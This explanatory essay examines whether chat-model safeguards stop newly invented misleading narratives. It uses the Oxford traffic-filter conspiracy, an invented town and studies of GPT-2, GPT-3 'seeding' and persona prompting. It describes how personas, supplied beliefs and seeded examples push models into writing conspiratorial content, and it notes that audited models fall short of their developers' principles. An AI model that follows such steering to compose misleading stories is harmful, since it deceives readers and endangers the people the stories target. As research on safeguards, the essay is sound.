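# Whether safeguards stop chat models from generating original misleading narratives

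## Original misleading stories and the safeguards meant to stop them

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write text in reply to typed requests. A user can ask one for an article that misleads its readers, and the companies that run the models have built safeguards against such requests. A safeguard is any policy, training method, filter, instruction or monitoring meant to prevent harmful use of a model. Famous falsehoods are easier to guard against because somebody has already checked them. No such check exists for an original misleading narrative, which is a newly composed story that leads readers to a false or unsupported conclusion and does not match a falsehood already on record.

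### The 15-minute city and the Oxford traffic filters

People wrote misleading stories long before chat models existed, and fact-checkers have followed one about traffic cameras in Oxford quite closely. The story starts with the "15-minute city", a planning idea that Carlos Moreno, a business professor at the University of Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, proposed in 2016. *Introducing the "15-Minute City"* (Moreno et al., 2021) describes a city whose residents can reach all their basic essentials within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle. It lists six functions that should lie within that distance: living, working, commerce, healthcare, education and entertainment. Nothing in the idea stops anyone from travelling further. Anne Hidalgo made it part of her successful campaign for re-election as mayor of Paris in 2020.

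Oxford had two separate projects, run by different councils. The city council put "15-minute neighbourhoods" into its draft local plan to add shops, healthcare and parks to districts that lacked them. The county council wanted to cut congestion with traffic filters, which are cameras that read number plates. A driver who passes one by car at certain hours without a permit or an exemption gets a fine in the post. In a joint statement with the city council, Oxfordshire County Council (2022) traced the filters to a 2015 transport strategy. The county consulted on them in 2019 and again in autumn 2022, when 5,700 people answered its survey, and its cabinet approved a trial on 29 November 2022. Residents would still be able to drive to every part of the city at any time, though sometimes by a longer route.

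The false story combined the two projects. The phrase "climate lockdown" had been on social media since September 2020. Logically Facts' *How 15-minute cities became a conspiratorial talking point* (2023) found that users applied it to a traffic plan in Canterbury in late October 2022 and to Oxford in early December. Between those dates, some local reporting was careless. Pallavi Sethi, who traced the Oxford version, found that an Oxford Mail headline said the filters would divide the city into "15-minute" neighbourhoods. The paper had also turned a councillor's remark that the plan was definitely going ahead into an insistence that it would go ahead whether people liked it or not. Conspiracy websites picked up the wording. One online article claimed that the county had approved a "climate lockdown" that would lock residents into one of six zones. Reuters found the article false, but by then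 people had shared it thousands of times, as the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (2023) reported.

Council staff and councillors received abuse, some of it serious enough to report to the police, and Moreno received death threats. About 2,000 people demonstrated in Oxford on 18 February 2023.

Much of the story consisted of distorted facts. The number of filters, six, was correct, and the 15-minute neighbourhoods were a real proposal. Full Fact's *Oxford traffic scheme won't 'confine' residents to specific neighbourhoods* suggested that the idea that residents would need "permission" might have come from the real permits. For Facebook's fact-checking scheme, Full Fact rated the claim "missing context", a milder label than "false". That label is reasonable for the material the story used, but it seems odd for the conclusion, which was untrue.

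The story persisted despite corrections. In January 2026 the Telegraph again presented the filters as a plan to split Oxford into six 15-minute neighbourhoods; Sethi (2026) pointed out that the newspaper seemed to have confused six roads with six districts. The filters, which have no barriers, began operating on 28 September 2026. According to Oxfordshire County Council's *Traffic Filters Trial*, residents of the Oxford permit area can have 100 free day passes a year and those of the wider county area can have 25. The fine is £70, and the experimental order behind the trial can last at most 18 months.

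### Objections that do not depend on the false story

Many people dislike traffic filters for ordinary reasons, and a safeguard that treated them all as conspiracy theorists would itself do harm. In *Decoding the 15-Minute City Debate*, Marquet, Anguelovski and colleagues (2024) sort criticism of the 15-minute city into four tiers by how much evidence supports it. From least to most supported, these are fears of climate confinement, a general distrust of central planning, the wish to keep driving freely, and worries that improved neighbourhoods will price out poorer residents. Marquet and colleagues regard the last as grounded in research. They are sympathetic to the 15-minute city, so their ranking is not neutral, but they accept that the conspiracy theories often grow out of real concerns, such as distrust of elites.

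Some objections came from Oxford itself. Before the filters started, the county ran a temporary £5 congestion charge. The Oxford Magazine's *Businesses claim Oxford traffic measures are damaging trade amid calls for transparency* reported survey results in which 58 per cent of shopfront businesses had seen fewer customers since the charge came in. The county's transport lead cited another figure from the same data, that nearly 80 per cent of businesses that gave a view said they were doing as well as a year earlier or better. A campaign group, Open Roads for Oxford, challenged the charge in the High Court, arguing that the consultation had been inadequate and that the council had breached its equality duty. Smulian's *County council defends High Court challenge to road charging scheme* reported that the judge held no ground had a realistic prospect of success. Losing the case does not make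 the campaigners' arguments misinformation.

The same fact can support fair criticism or a misleading story. On 30 November 2026, Oxfordshire County Council published its first month of monitoring data in *Park and ride use and city centre footfall rise in first month*. The council reported that bus journey times had fallen by 35 per cent on St Clements and acknowledged complaints about congestion on Botley Road. It withheld general traffic journey times, saying it had found possible inconsistencies in its supplier's data. A resident can fairly press for those figures, but a writer who reports that the council is withholding them without giving its reason can make readers suspicious without saying anything false.

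### Claims, narratives and kinds of deception

A claim is a single statement that someone can check. One claim about Oxford was that a public consultation had found 93 per cent of people against the filters. It was based on a report on 4,814 free-text answers to a question about the scheme's benefits. Analysts had sorted the answers by theme and counted 7 per cent as broadly supportive and 8 per cent as broadly opposed. Somebody had assumed that everyone outside the 7 per cent was opposed. Anyone can check that the 93 per cent figure is not in the 73-page report.

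A narrative is a set of claims and hints joined into a story with actors, motives and a conclusion. It is harder to check than a single claim because readers are persuaded partly by the motives and the order in which the writer places things. In the zones story, the actors were officials and their motive was to control the population. A reader could verify the cameras, the permits and the council vote and still come away with a false belief.

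Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Misinformation is false or misleading content regardless of intent, so the term covers what is spread both by someone who invents a hoax and by a worried neighbour who forwards it. Wardle and Derakhshan (2017), in *Information disorder*, a report for the Council of Europe, instead distinguish the two by intent to harm. They define misinformation as false content shared without meaning harm, and disinformation as false content shared to cause harm. They also use "mal-information" for genuine information spread to cause harm. Under a definition that requires falsity, a story built mostly from facts may not count as disinformation. The definition used here includes such a story if it is misleading and spread with intent to deceive.

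A conspiracy theory explains events by a secret plan of two or more actors. Most of those that come up in tests of chat models are false, but some conspiracy theories are true. People who suspected the Nixon White House of covering up its links to the Watergate burglary were right. A safeguard therefore should not treat every mention of a secret plan as false.

Paltering means actively using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying by commission, which means actively using false statements, and lying by omission, which means passively leaving out relevant information. The remark about withheld journey times would be paltering if the writer knew the council's reason and meant readers to suspect a cover-up.

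A story can stop counting as original within days. The Oxford version was fairly new in late November 2022, although it borrowed the older idea of a climate lockdown. Once Reuters and Full Fact had published their fact-checks, it was a documented falsehood.

### An invented town

Real cases make awkward test material, since the facts shift and a model may have read the fact-checks. An invented case avoids both problems. Suppose a town installs camera-enforced traffic filters, and take these eight statements about it:

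1. The council has installed cameras on five roads into the town centre.
2. The cameras read the number plate of every vehicle that passes.
3. Drivers who pass without a permit during operating hours receive a fine.
4. Residents can apply for a free permit that covers a limited number of days each year.
5. The council paid an outside consultant to help design the scheme.
6. The consultant once spoke at an international conference on cities and climate.
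7. Other speakers at that conference called for fewer car journeys.
8. The filters are the first step in a secret plan to confine residents to their own districts.

In the example, statements 1 to 7 are true, but no document, witness or council decision points to the plan described in statement 8. No fact-checker has refuted statement 8 either, because the town does not exist and nobody has ever made the claim. The story becomes misleading at the step from statement 7 to statement 8. A writer can assert the plan openly or leave readers to infer it.

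Honest writers can use the same seven facts. A shopkeeper might complain that the fines drive customers away, a civil liberties group might ask how long the council keeps the number-plate records, and a local reporter might look into how the consultant got the contract. All of them would have good reason to ask a chat model for help, and none of them needs statement 8 to make their point.

### Answering, writing up and composing

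A user can bring misleading stories to a chat model in three different ways, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others.

The simplest case is a question about a known falsehood, such as whether Oxford's traffic filters will confine residents to zones. The model needs the right facts, which for Oxford are available in council statements and fact-checks, but these can go out of date. Sethi correctly wrote in early 2026 that neither the filters nor the 15-minute neighbourhoods had come into effect, but the filters took effect on 28 September. A model trained on text from the spring could reject the conspiracy theory and still misinform the user about whether the filters are operating.

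A user can also ask the model to present a known falsehood as fact, for example in an article announcing Oxford's climate lockdown. Accurate information is no longer enough, because the model also has to detect what the user is asking for and either decline or respond more safely, such as with an article about the rumour and why it is false. The claim is at least identifiable, since it has a name and a published refutation.

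That help is missing when the misleading story is new. The invented town's story has no fact-check to recall and no familiar phrase to recognize. The user supplies seven true statements and wants an article that uses them to imply the eighth. Much of the article would be accurate, and the request may resemble the shopkeeper's or the reporter's. To handle it well, a model or a filter has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which is a different skill from remembering that a particular claim is false.

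A model that answers questions accurately may still not refuse to write misleading stories. It might explain that Oxford has no zones and then, in the same conversation, write an invented town's secret plan. Audits that ask chatbots about famous conspiracy theories are useful, but they mostly measure how well chatbots answer questions.

### Where a safeguard can act

Companies can intervene at several points between writing their rules and reviewing what users have done with the model.

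| Point | What it works on | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The uses a company permits or forbids | Gives staff grounds to act against a user, and gives the people who build the other safeguards a target |
| Training | The model itself, mostly before release | Teaches the model to decline certain requests or answer them only in a safe form (refusal training) |
| Input filter | The user's request | Blocks or flags it before the model answers |
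| Instructions to the model | Text that the company or an app developer places ahead of the conversation | Sets limits for the answer, for example by requiring truthful statements (an accuracy constraint) |
| Output filter | The model's answer | Blocks or flags it, sometimes after comparing it with a database of claims already found false (claim matching) |
| Account monitoring | The activity of one account or a group of accounts over time | Lets staff warn, restrict or ban users |

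These safeguards differ in how much context they cover. A content filter, a program separate from the model, typically examines a request or an answer, and it may find nothing wrong with one article about the invented town. Account monitoring could detect that the same user has ordered forty versions under forty names, which would suggest an influence operation, a coordinated effort to shape opinion through fake identities, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. But monitoring usually happens after the model has written the text. When a user downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can run without its maker's supervision, the model keeps its training but loses the maker's filters and account checks.

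Red-teaming is missing from the table because it blocks nothing. Red-teamers test a model by acting as hostile or careless users, and often report a compliance rate, the share of their requests that the model carried out. If a tester gets a model to write about the invented town's secret plan, the next user can too, until the company changes the training, a filter or something else on the list. The rate also depends on what the testers asked for, so a low rate on requests to write up famous hoaxes doesn't show how the model would handle a new story. A low rate can also come from over-refusal, which means declining legitimate requests. A model that declined every request about traffic cameras would have a compliance rate of zero, but it would also turn away the shopkeeper, the civil liberties group and the reporter. Testers can detect over-refusal only if they send some honest requests as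 well.

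## How a language model composes a new conspiratorial story

A chat model writes a story about a secret plan the same way it writes a recipe, by adding one word at a time. Training sets parameters that make some continuations of a text more likely than others. These parameters are enough for the model to produce a conspiracy theory about a town where nobody has ever suspected a conspiracy, without a stock of plots to choose from.

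### One word after another

A language model takes a text and gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, software adjusts the model's parameters until the tokens that came next in a huge collection of writing get high probabilities. To produce an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

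The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last factor is the probability of the final word given all the words before it. In a chat, those earlier words include the user's request and any instructions from the company.

Suppose the text so far is "The council installed the cameras to" and only three words can follow: "reduce" with a probability of 0.6, "raise" with 0.3 and "track" with 0.1. (These numbers are invented, and a real model spreads its probabilities over many thousands of words.) If "congestion" follows "reduce" with a probability of 0.5, the phrase "reduce congestion" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If "residents" follows "track" with a probability of 0.4, "track residents" has a probability of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the model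 would write it in about one answer in 25.

Chat software usually samples the next word, drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely words. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then dividing each by their sum, 0.46.

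| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reduce | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| raise | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| track | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the software ends up choosing the most likely word every time. This is called greedy decoding, and here it would always give "reduce".

Adding the words "Leaked papers reveal that" to the front of the sentence might raise the probability of "track" from 0.1 to 0.6, although nobody has leaked anything and the cameras are the same. The procedure never compares the sentence with the council's minutes or anything else outside the text.

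Models still get a great deal right because their training text contains many true sentences and companies train them further to answer accurately. This works best for well-documented subjects. The training text may contain nothing about a new traffic scheme in a small town. A model with a search tool can fetch the council's web page, but the page then becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next word, and a user who wants a misleading article has no reason to ask for the page. Developers can also train a model to question a claim before writing it up, which adds a step that the model also carries out by generating words.

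### Reciting a theory and recombining its parts

A model can produce a false story because it has seen that story many times, or because it has combined familiar pieces in a new way. In *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021) call a theory "memorized" if it has an exact match in the training data, and "generalized" if it has no exact match but follows the same ideas. They call text "hallucinated" if it is factually wrong and does not follow any existing conspiracy theory about its topic.

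The tests used GPT-2, a 2019 model that only continued text and had none of a chat model's later training. The researchers did not have its training data, so they could not tell exact copies from paraphrases and counted both as memorized. The figures therefore show how often GPT-2 affirmed a known theory in any wording, but give little indication of how much of the wording it copied.

Levy and colleagues chose 17 well-known topics, including the Moon landing and the Kennedy assassination, and wrote a neutral opening for each. GPT-2 continued each opening 20 times, producing 340 short texts per setting. Seven crowd workers compared each text with a passage describing the known theories about its topic and voted on whether the text affirmed one. The researchers then checked by hand the texts that had clear support. A text counted if it stated that the Earth is flat, but not if it called the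 flat Earth a conspiracy theory.

At the default temperature of 1, nearly 10 per cent of the texts from the largest version of GPT-2 tested affirmed a known conspiracy theory. The share was about half that for the medium version and a little over 1 per cent for the small one. Lowering the temperature generally raised the share, though it dipped slightly at greedy decoding. The increase came from topics such as UFOs, 9/11 and the Illuminati, for which the conspiracy theory must have been among GPT-2's most likely continuations.

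Levy and colleagues recommended some randomness in the choice of words to reduce the risk that a model repeats theories it has deeply memorized. This makes sense for the theories they counted, but their workers were looking for known theories and would have marked a text with a new falsehood about the Moon landing as free of conspiracy theories. A higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, may therefore have replaced some old falsehoods with new ones, and the percentages could not have shown it.

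Another of their experiments gives a hint that this happened. They had GPT-2 write 5,000 conspiracy theories at each of three temperatures and compared each theory with the first page of Google results for it. At the lower temperatures, texts to which GPT-2 assigned higher probability tended to overlap more with the search results. At a temperature of 1 the relationship was much weaker, and Levy and colleagues thought the extra randomness might be producing more hallucinated theories. Overlap with a page of search results is a crude test, since a theory can be widespread on the web in different wording.

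Researchers can measure novelty better when a model's training text is public. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) uses the open training collections of the OLMo models to calculate how predictable each word is. For each word, the method finds the longest run of words immediately before it that also occurs in the collection. It then divides the number of times the word follows that run by the number of times the run occurs. If a run appears 200 times and "residents" follows it 10 times, the value is 0.05. A passage with many low values contains word sequences that are rare in the training text.

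*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) cites earlier findings that models memorize more when they are larger and when their training data contains duplicates. A famous hoax, copied across thousands of websites, should therefore be easy for a model to recite. A model is less likely to have memorized a rumour from one town's Facebook group, so if it writes something similar, it has probably assembled the story rather than recited it.

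### The shape of a conspiracy story

Conspiracy theories have a standard structure, which makes a new one easier to assemble. *How conspiracy theories are defined*, a systematic review of academic definitions, found that most combine several features. The core features are intention, a coalition of actors and secrecy, and others include power, malevolence and contradiction of the official account. Lay people know the pattern too. For *The Sarrazin effect*, interviewers asked 38 students, friends and relatives at the University of Bamberg what most conspiracy theories contain, and sorted the answers into six categories.

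A typical story has hidden actors working together, a motive that is almost always bad, and facts that seem innocent until the reader considers that motive. Lewandowsky and Cook, in *The Conspiracy Theory Handbook* (2020), call this last trait "re-interpreting randomness", meaning that small accidents become part of the plan. The story also explains why there is no proof. *Injustice Without Evidence* points out that the assumed secrecy makes these theories hard to disprove, because a reader would expect competent plotters to leave no documents. Some versions treat evidence against the theory as part of the cover-up. In the invented town, the consultant's conference would be the suggestive fact, and the plan would be missing because the council had hidden it.

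*An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative frameworks* (Tangherlini, Shahsavari and colleagues, 2020) mapped this kind of structure by computer and compared a false theory with a real plot. The false theory, Pizzagate, claimed in 2016 that senior Democrats ran a child-trafficking ring from a Washington pizzeria. In the real plot, Bridgegate, allies of New Jersey's governor closed toll lanes to the George Washington Bridge in September 2013 to punish a mayor who had not endorsed him, and said the closures were for a traffic study.

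Tangherlini and colleagues used software to extract the people, places and things in 17,498 forum posts about Pizzagate and 385 news reports about Bridgegate, along with the relationships between them, and to draw each story as a network. The Pizzagate network joined four areas that normally have little to do with one another: Democratic politics, the Podesta brothers, casual dining, and child trafficking and Satanism. The theorists connected them through their reading of hacked emails that WikiLeaks had published. When the researchers removed the links that came from WikiLeaks, the network fell into separate pieces. The Bridgegate network stayed in one piece even without an important conspirator, because everyone in it already belonged to New Jersey politics.

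Pizzagate had its full cast within about a month, while new names kept appearing in Bridgegate for nearly six years as reporters and courts found out more. Tangherlini and colleagues proposed that conspiracy theories in general have few actors, several loosely connected areas and a cast that settles early.

They stated that two cases cannot establish this. Part of the contrast may also come from the kind of writing, because one network came from forum posts and the other from professional journalism, where court cases give reporters new names to print. The software also ignored the order of events, which matters a good deal to how a story persuades.

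Their most relevant point for text generation is that a settled framework can yield new stories. A writer can combine the known actors and relationships into an episode that fits the framework, even if nobody has told it before. A language model's training text contains a vast number of stories with the same relationships and different names, although the model doesn't store those relationships as a diagram. Once a request mentions officials, cameras and something hidden, a sentence about the officials' real motives becomes a likely continuation. The model then uses the names of local roads and councillors where other stories used other names.

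Newer evidence suggests that models pick up the form of a conspiracy story separately from its topic. *ConspirED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) labelled 1,974 excerpts from conspiracy articles, on subjects from Princess Diana's death to COVID-19, with the traits in Lewandowsky and Cook's handbook. The most common traits were extreme suspicion of official accounts and claims of evil intent. The open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, given a short version of the annotators' guidelines, scored about 61 out of 100 at identifying an excerpt's main trait. Human annotators scored about 70 and often disagreed with each other.

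Models also often preserve the suspicion in a conspiracy story when they rewrite it in smoother prose. Bates and colleagues found this when they asked six models to make excerpts sound more journalistic. The models complied fully for 40.3 per cent of the conspiracy excerpts and 19.7 per cent of the fact-checked false claims, though the excerpts were also much longer. The experiment tests style more than invention, because the models were given a story to rewrite.

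### GPT-3 and narrative seeding

In May 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, the best-known early test of whether a language model could invent misleading stories. It studied GPT-3, which OpenAI had unveiled the year before and had opened only to selected users. The researchers tried the model on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns, sometimes with a person writing the instructions and choosing among the outputs.

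| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a short prompt such as a headline | Good, and more consistent after extra training |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten with a new slant | Reasonably good, in a small test |
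| Seeding | A new narrative that could become the basis of a conspiracy theory | Easily matched the style of QAnon; effect on followers unknown |
| Wedging | Messages meant to divide people by race, religion or another trait | Credible within minutes, with human help |
| Persuasion | Arguments about Afghanistan and about sanctions on China | Changed some survey answers, with human help |

In the persuasion test, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people.

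Seeding is the task closest to writing an original misleading narrative. The researchers used QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump is secretly at war with a ring of child traffickers. The theory grew out of cryptic posts by an anonymous figure called Q. The researchers gave GPT-3 six of Q's messages as examples and had it write more. According to a Vice article that CSET reposted, the new messages formed their own narrative within the theory and used its usual villains, such as Hillary Clinton.

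*Disinformation at Scale* (Lohn and Musser, 2021) includes a sample of GPT-3's writing in the style of Q. It consists of short questions about somebody's trip abroad, a country's main export and the source of large donations, followed by names and accusing words in capitals. Few lines make a claim that anyone could check. Readers have to supply the connection, as Q's followers were used to doing. Lohn and Musser noticed that the style suited GPT-3's weaknesses, since vagueness and the occasional contradiction look normal in a Q message.

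The term "seeding" overstates what this test showed. GPT-3 had six examples to imitate, and QAnon already had a cast of characters, so the test showed only that the model could extend an existing story. The researchers thought it could probably do the same for other conspiracy theories. They did not know how QAnon's followers would have received the messages, because ethical rules kept them from trying. They considered their results a low-end estimate because they expected a hostile government to have more resources and fewer scruples, but they could not say whether any government would make the effort.

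Researchers at the Middlebury Institute got a similar result from GPT-3 in 2020 with material from extremist forums. VentureBeat reported in *Cutting-edge language models can produce convincing misinformation if we don't stop them* that the model could write new topics and opening posts, all of which stayed within the forums' ideologies.

The logic of GPT-3's texts tended to break down after a few paragraphs, according to a CSET interview with Andrew Lohn, one of the Georgetown authors. When GPT-3 wrote articles from New York Times headlines, the researchers' classifier matched only 52 per cent of them to that newspaper's style. Lohn also suspected that GPT-3 drifted into fiction and invented facts when a prompt did not read like news. Current models write long, coherent articles, so the weaknesses of 2021 no longer offer any protection. Lohn's guess about fiction still illustrates the mechanism,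 since the opening of a text affects what kind of text is likely to follow.

### Personas

A persona is a description of a character that a user or developer asks a model to adopt. The description is added to the text before the answer, which changes which answers are likely. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2025) measured how far personas can push a model towards conspiratorial views.

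Researchers combined four psychological questionnaires about conspiracy beliefs into a set of 126 items and gave them to four open-weight models: Gemma 3, a copy of Gemma 3 without its safeguards, Qwen3 and Mistral Small. Each model rated its agreement with one item at a time from 1 to 5 and then gave a reason. Most items describe a general outlook, such as the belief that the public never hears about many important events, rather than a specific theory.

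With no persona, the models agreed moderately that the truth is hidden from the public (an average of 3.8) and that there are no coincidences (3.4). They tended to reject claims about UFOs (2.2). People also agree with many of the items about hidden truths, but the models agreed more than people did that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities. They averaged 3.8 on that item, compared with 2.9 for people in an earlier survey.

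Corso and colleagues then added 160 personas, which covered every combination of two age groups, two sexes, white and non-white, richer and poorer, and two political leanings. The personas moved the answers towards the neutral score of 3, so the models agreed more with the items they had previously rejected outright. The differences between groups were statistically significant but mostly small.

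Supplying beliefs had a far bigger effect. When the instructions listed conspiratorial statements as the character's beliefs, average agreement rose above 4.5 on all five conspiracy themes but hardly changed on unrelated control items. The models also agreed slightly more with statements in favour of open-minded thinking, although people who think this way tend to believe less in conspiracies. Corso and colleagues suggest that the models may associate alternative explanations with open-mindedness, or that they do not reproduce human psychology very well.

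A score above 4.5 shows that a model adopted the supplied profile, not that it acquired a belief. The researchers call this ordinary instruction-following, but they worried that the models did it without the refusals that more openly harmful requests usually meet. They collected ratings and short justifications, and left longer content to future research. A model that answers a questionnaire as a committed conspiracy theorist would probably also write an article as one, but that is an inference. The models were medium-sized, and the strongest current ones may behave differently.

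### How new is a new story?

Whether a conspiratorial story counts as new depends on whether its wording or its ideas have to be new. Most research on the novelty of generated text has compared word sequences with those in the training data, according to *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), which proposes a measure based on meaning. A fresh paraphrase of the flat-Earth theory can look highly original when only word sequences are compared. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* adds a score for quality to account for gibberish, which is also original.

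Neither approach quite fits a misleading story, because a story can make new claims within an old plot. An article about a secret plan in the invented town would accuse people whom nobody has accused before, but anyone who remembers the "climate lockdown" would recognize the plot. In Levy and colleagues' terms, the article would be generalized if judged by its plot and hallucinated if judged by its claims. The claims matter more for safeguards because nobody has fact-checked them.

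Published tests suggest that models mostly vary old plots. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked four models for 500-word stories in which a given statement was true, using ten conspiracy claims and ten fictional ones. In most of GPT-4 Turbo's conspiracy stories, somebody exposes a secret group's lie. In those from a smaller model, zephyr-7b-alpha, the world rejects the claim until somebody proves it. Khatun and Brown found the stories so similar that they doubted whether the models were generating anything new.

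That conclusion is too strong for current models. The four models tested date from 2023, and the requests were short and plain. A writer who had to make a conspiracy claim come true in 500 words might well build the plot around an exposed lie too. A user who rejects the obvious plot and asks for several alternatives would probably get more variety. None of these experiments tested whether a current model can invent a conspiracy theory whose plot has no close precedent.

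Human authors seldom invent entirely new plots either. The Oxford story borrowed its central idea, and Pizzagate reused older tales of Satanic abuse. If people can mislead thousands with a borrowed plot and some local detail, a model does not need to invent a better one. To find out how often models do more than borrow, researchers would have to sort the models' stories into copies, variations and inventions. Levy and colleagues left this for future work because they considered it difficult.

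## What company policies forbid and what they allow

A company has to decide which misleading stories are unacceptable before it can suspend users for requesting them or train a model to decline them. AI companies publish these decisions in two kinds of document. A usage policy sets rules for customers, who can lose access if they break them. A behaviour document describes how the model should respond, and the company trains the model to match it.

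### The rules in force

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, ban using the company's services to "manipulate or deceive people". The examples include deceit, fraud, impersonation, political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. A separate entry bans defamation. The policies do not mention misinformation, disinformation or conspiracy theories. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, but it has written no general exception for satire or fiction.

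OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* limits the company's ban on campaigning to "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a political party or a ballot measure. Campaigners can have ChatGPT edit a speech or suggest "narrative themes" for a person to deliver, but they cannot use it to produce campaign emails, posts or comments for distribution. OpenAI also bans fake endorsements, fake voter letters and fake comments.

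OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In the October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), the company pledged not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. An earlier version prohibited helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, listed this prohibition among the platform rules, which outrank developer and user requests. A single misleading article for a town's general readership is neither clearly targeted nor clearly scaled, so the 2025 pledge gives little guidance about it.

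Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November 2026, covers this subject in much more detail. Under the heading "Do Not Create or Spread Disinformation", Anthropic bans deceptive or misleading information about people, groups, events, laws, regulations and procedures. It also bans false or misleading information about health and science, and "conspiratorial narratives meant to target a specific group, individual, or entity". Another entry bans impersonation and fake personas but exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction".

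A new section of the same policy covers deceptive campaigns, including fake media outlets, hidden sponsorship, networks of websites that conceal their common source, and attempts to plant misleading sources where search engines and AI systems will find them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the restrictions were spread over several sections. The combined rules apply to both commercial and political deception.

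Anthropic loosened other rules at the same time. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the new policy with the September 2025 version. The old version classed automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use, so publishers had to have a human review it and disclose the use of AI. The new version drops this category from its list of high-risk uses and also removes a ban on personalized vote and campaign targeting. However, enforcement became stricter, since Anthropic can now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the old version referred to learning of one.

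Anthropic's behaviour document, *Claude's Constitution*, relies less on rules. Askell and Carlsmith accept that clear rules are predictable and make violations easier to identify, but argue that rules often fail to anticipate every situation. They generally prefer to train good judgment, which is less predictable but can adapt to new cases. That adaptability is an advantage with original misleading narratives, because nobody can list them in advance. However, an outsider cannot easily work out what Claude should do with the invented town.

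The constitution also holds Claude to high standards of honesty. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz notes an exception for what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", such as playing a character or devil's advocate. The exception concerns Claude's own honesty, so a user who publishes the character's speech as fact can still break the usage policy.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified on 17 December 2024) is the shortest of the three usage policies. Four of its five entries on misinformation apply only to people who act "in order to deceive": impersonation without disclosure, misleading claims of expertise, false claims that a human alone created some content, and misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes or harmful health practices. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons,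 or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. When Google announced the policy, it also mentioned journalistic uses, which are not in the policy's list of exceptions.

*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) also briefly surveys other companies' policies as of June 2026. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models prohibits the "creation or promotion of disinformation", but its election statement contained nothing about safeguards for Llama or the Meta AI assistant. The French company Mistral had specific election policies and some guardrails. Bernard found no clear election policies at xAI and cited a San Francisco Standard report that the company's chatbot, Grok, would readily endorse candidates.

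Models do not always follow their developers' policies. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models from six developers, in which other models judged whether answers followed a developer's published principles. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent on OpenAI's principles but scored lower on some important ones, including avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent on Anthropic's. These models are now old, and in the main results each was judged by a model from the same company. The results are still a reason not to assume that a model does what a written principle says.

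### What the rules depend on

These policies can cover a request because of what the text says, why the user wants it, who appears to have written it or how many copies will go out. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combine these criteria differently.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity or misleading effect | No separate rule, but a general ban on deceiving people | Misleading information about people, events, laws and procedures, or about health and science | Misleading claims on listed subjects |
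| Intent to deceive | Implied by words such as "deceit" | Part of some rules, absent from others | Part of four of the five misinformation entries |
| Named target | Defamation | Conspiratorial narratives meant to target a person, group or entity | Harassment and bullying, but no rule on conspiracy stories |
| Fake identity | Impersonation, fake comments and testimonials | Fake personas, accounts, outlets and organizations | Undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive |
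| Scale | Campaign messages produced or distributed in bulk | Networks of outlets or accounts, bulk messages to voters | Spam |
| Protected process | Elections and ballot measures | Elections and other civic processes | Governmental and democratic processes |

None of the three companies requires that a fact-checker has already refuted a story, so a newly invented story about a secret plan can break the rules as easily as the claim that the Earth is flat.

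The differences between the policies matter most when a user is wrong but sincere. Suppose a resident of the invented town believes statement 8, that there is a secret plan to confine people to their districts, and wants help warning the neighbours. Google's rule on misleading claims would not apply, because the resident does not mean to deceive anyone. Anthropic's rule on misleading information does not require intent to deceive and, despite its heading, covers misinformation as well as disinformation. OpenAI's policy is less clear because it uses the word "deceive", which usually implies intent, without defining it.

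### Four requests about the invented town

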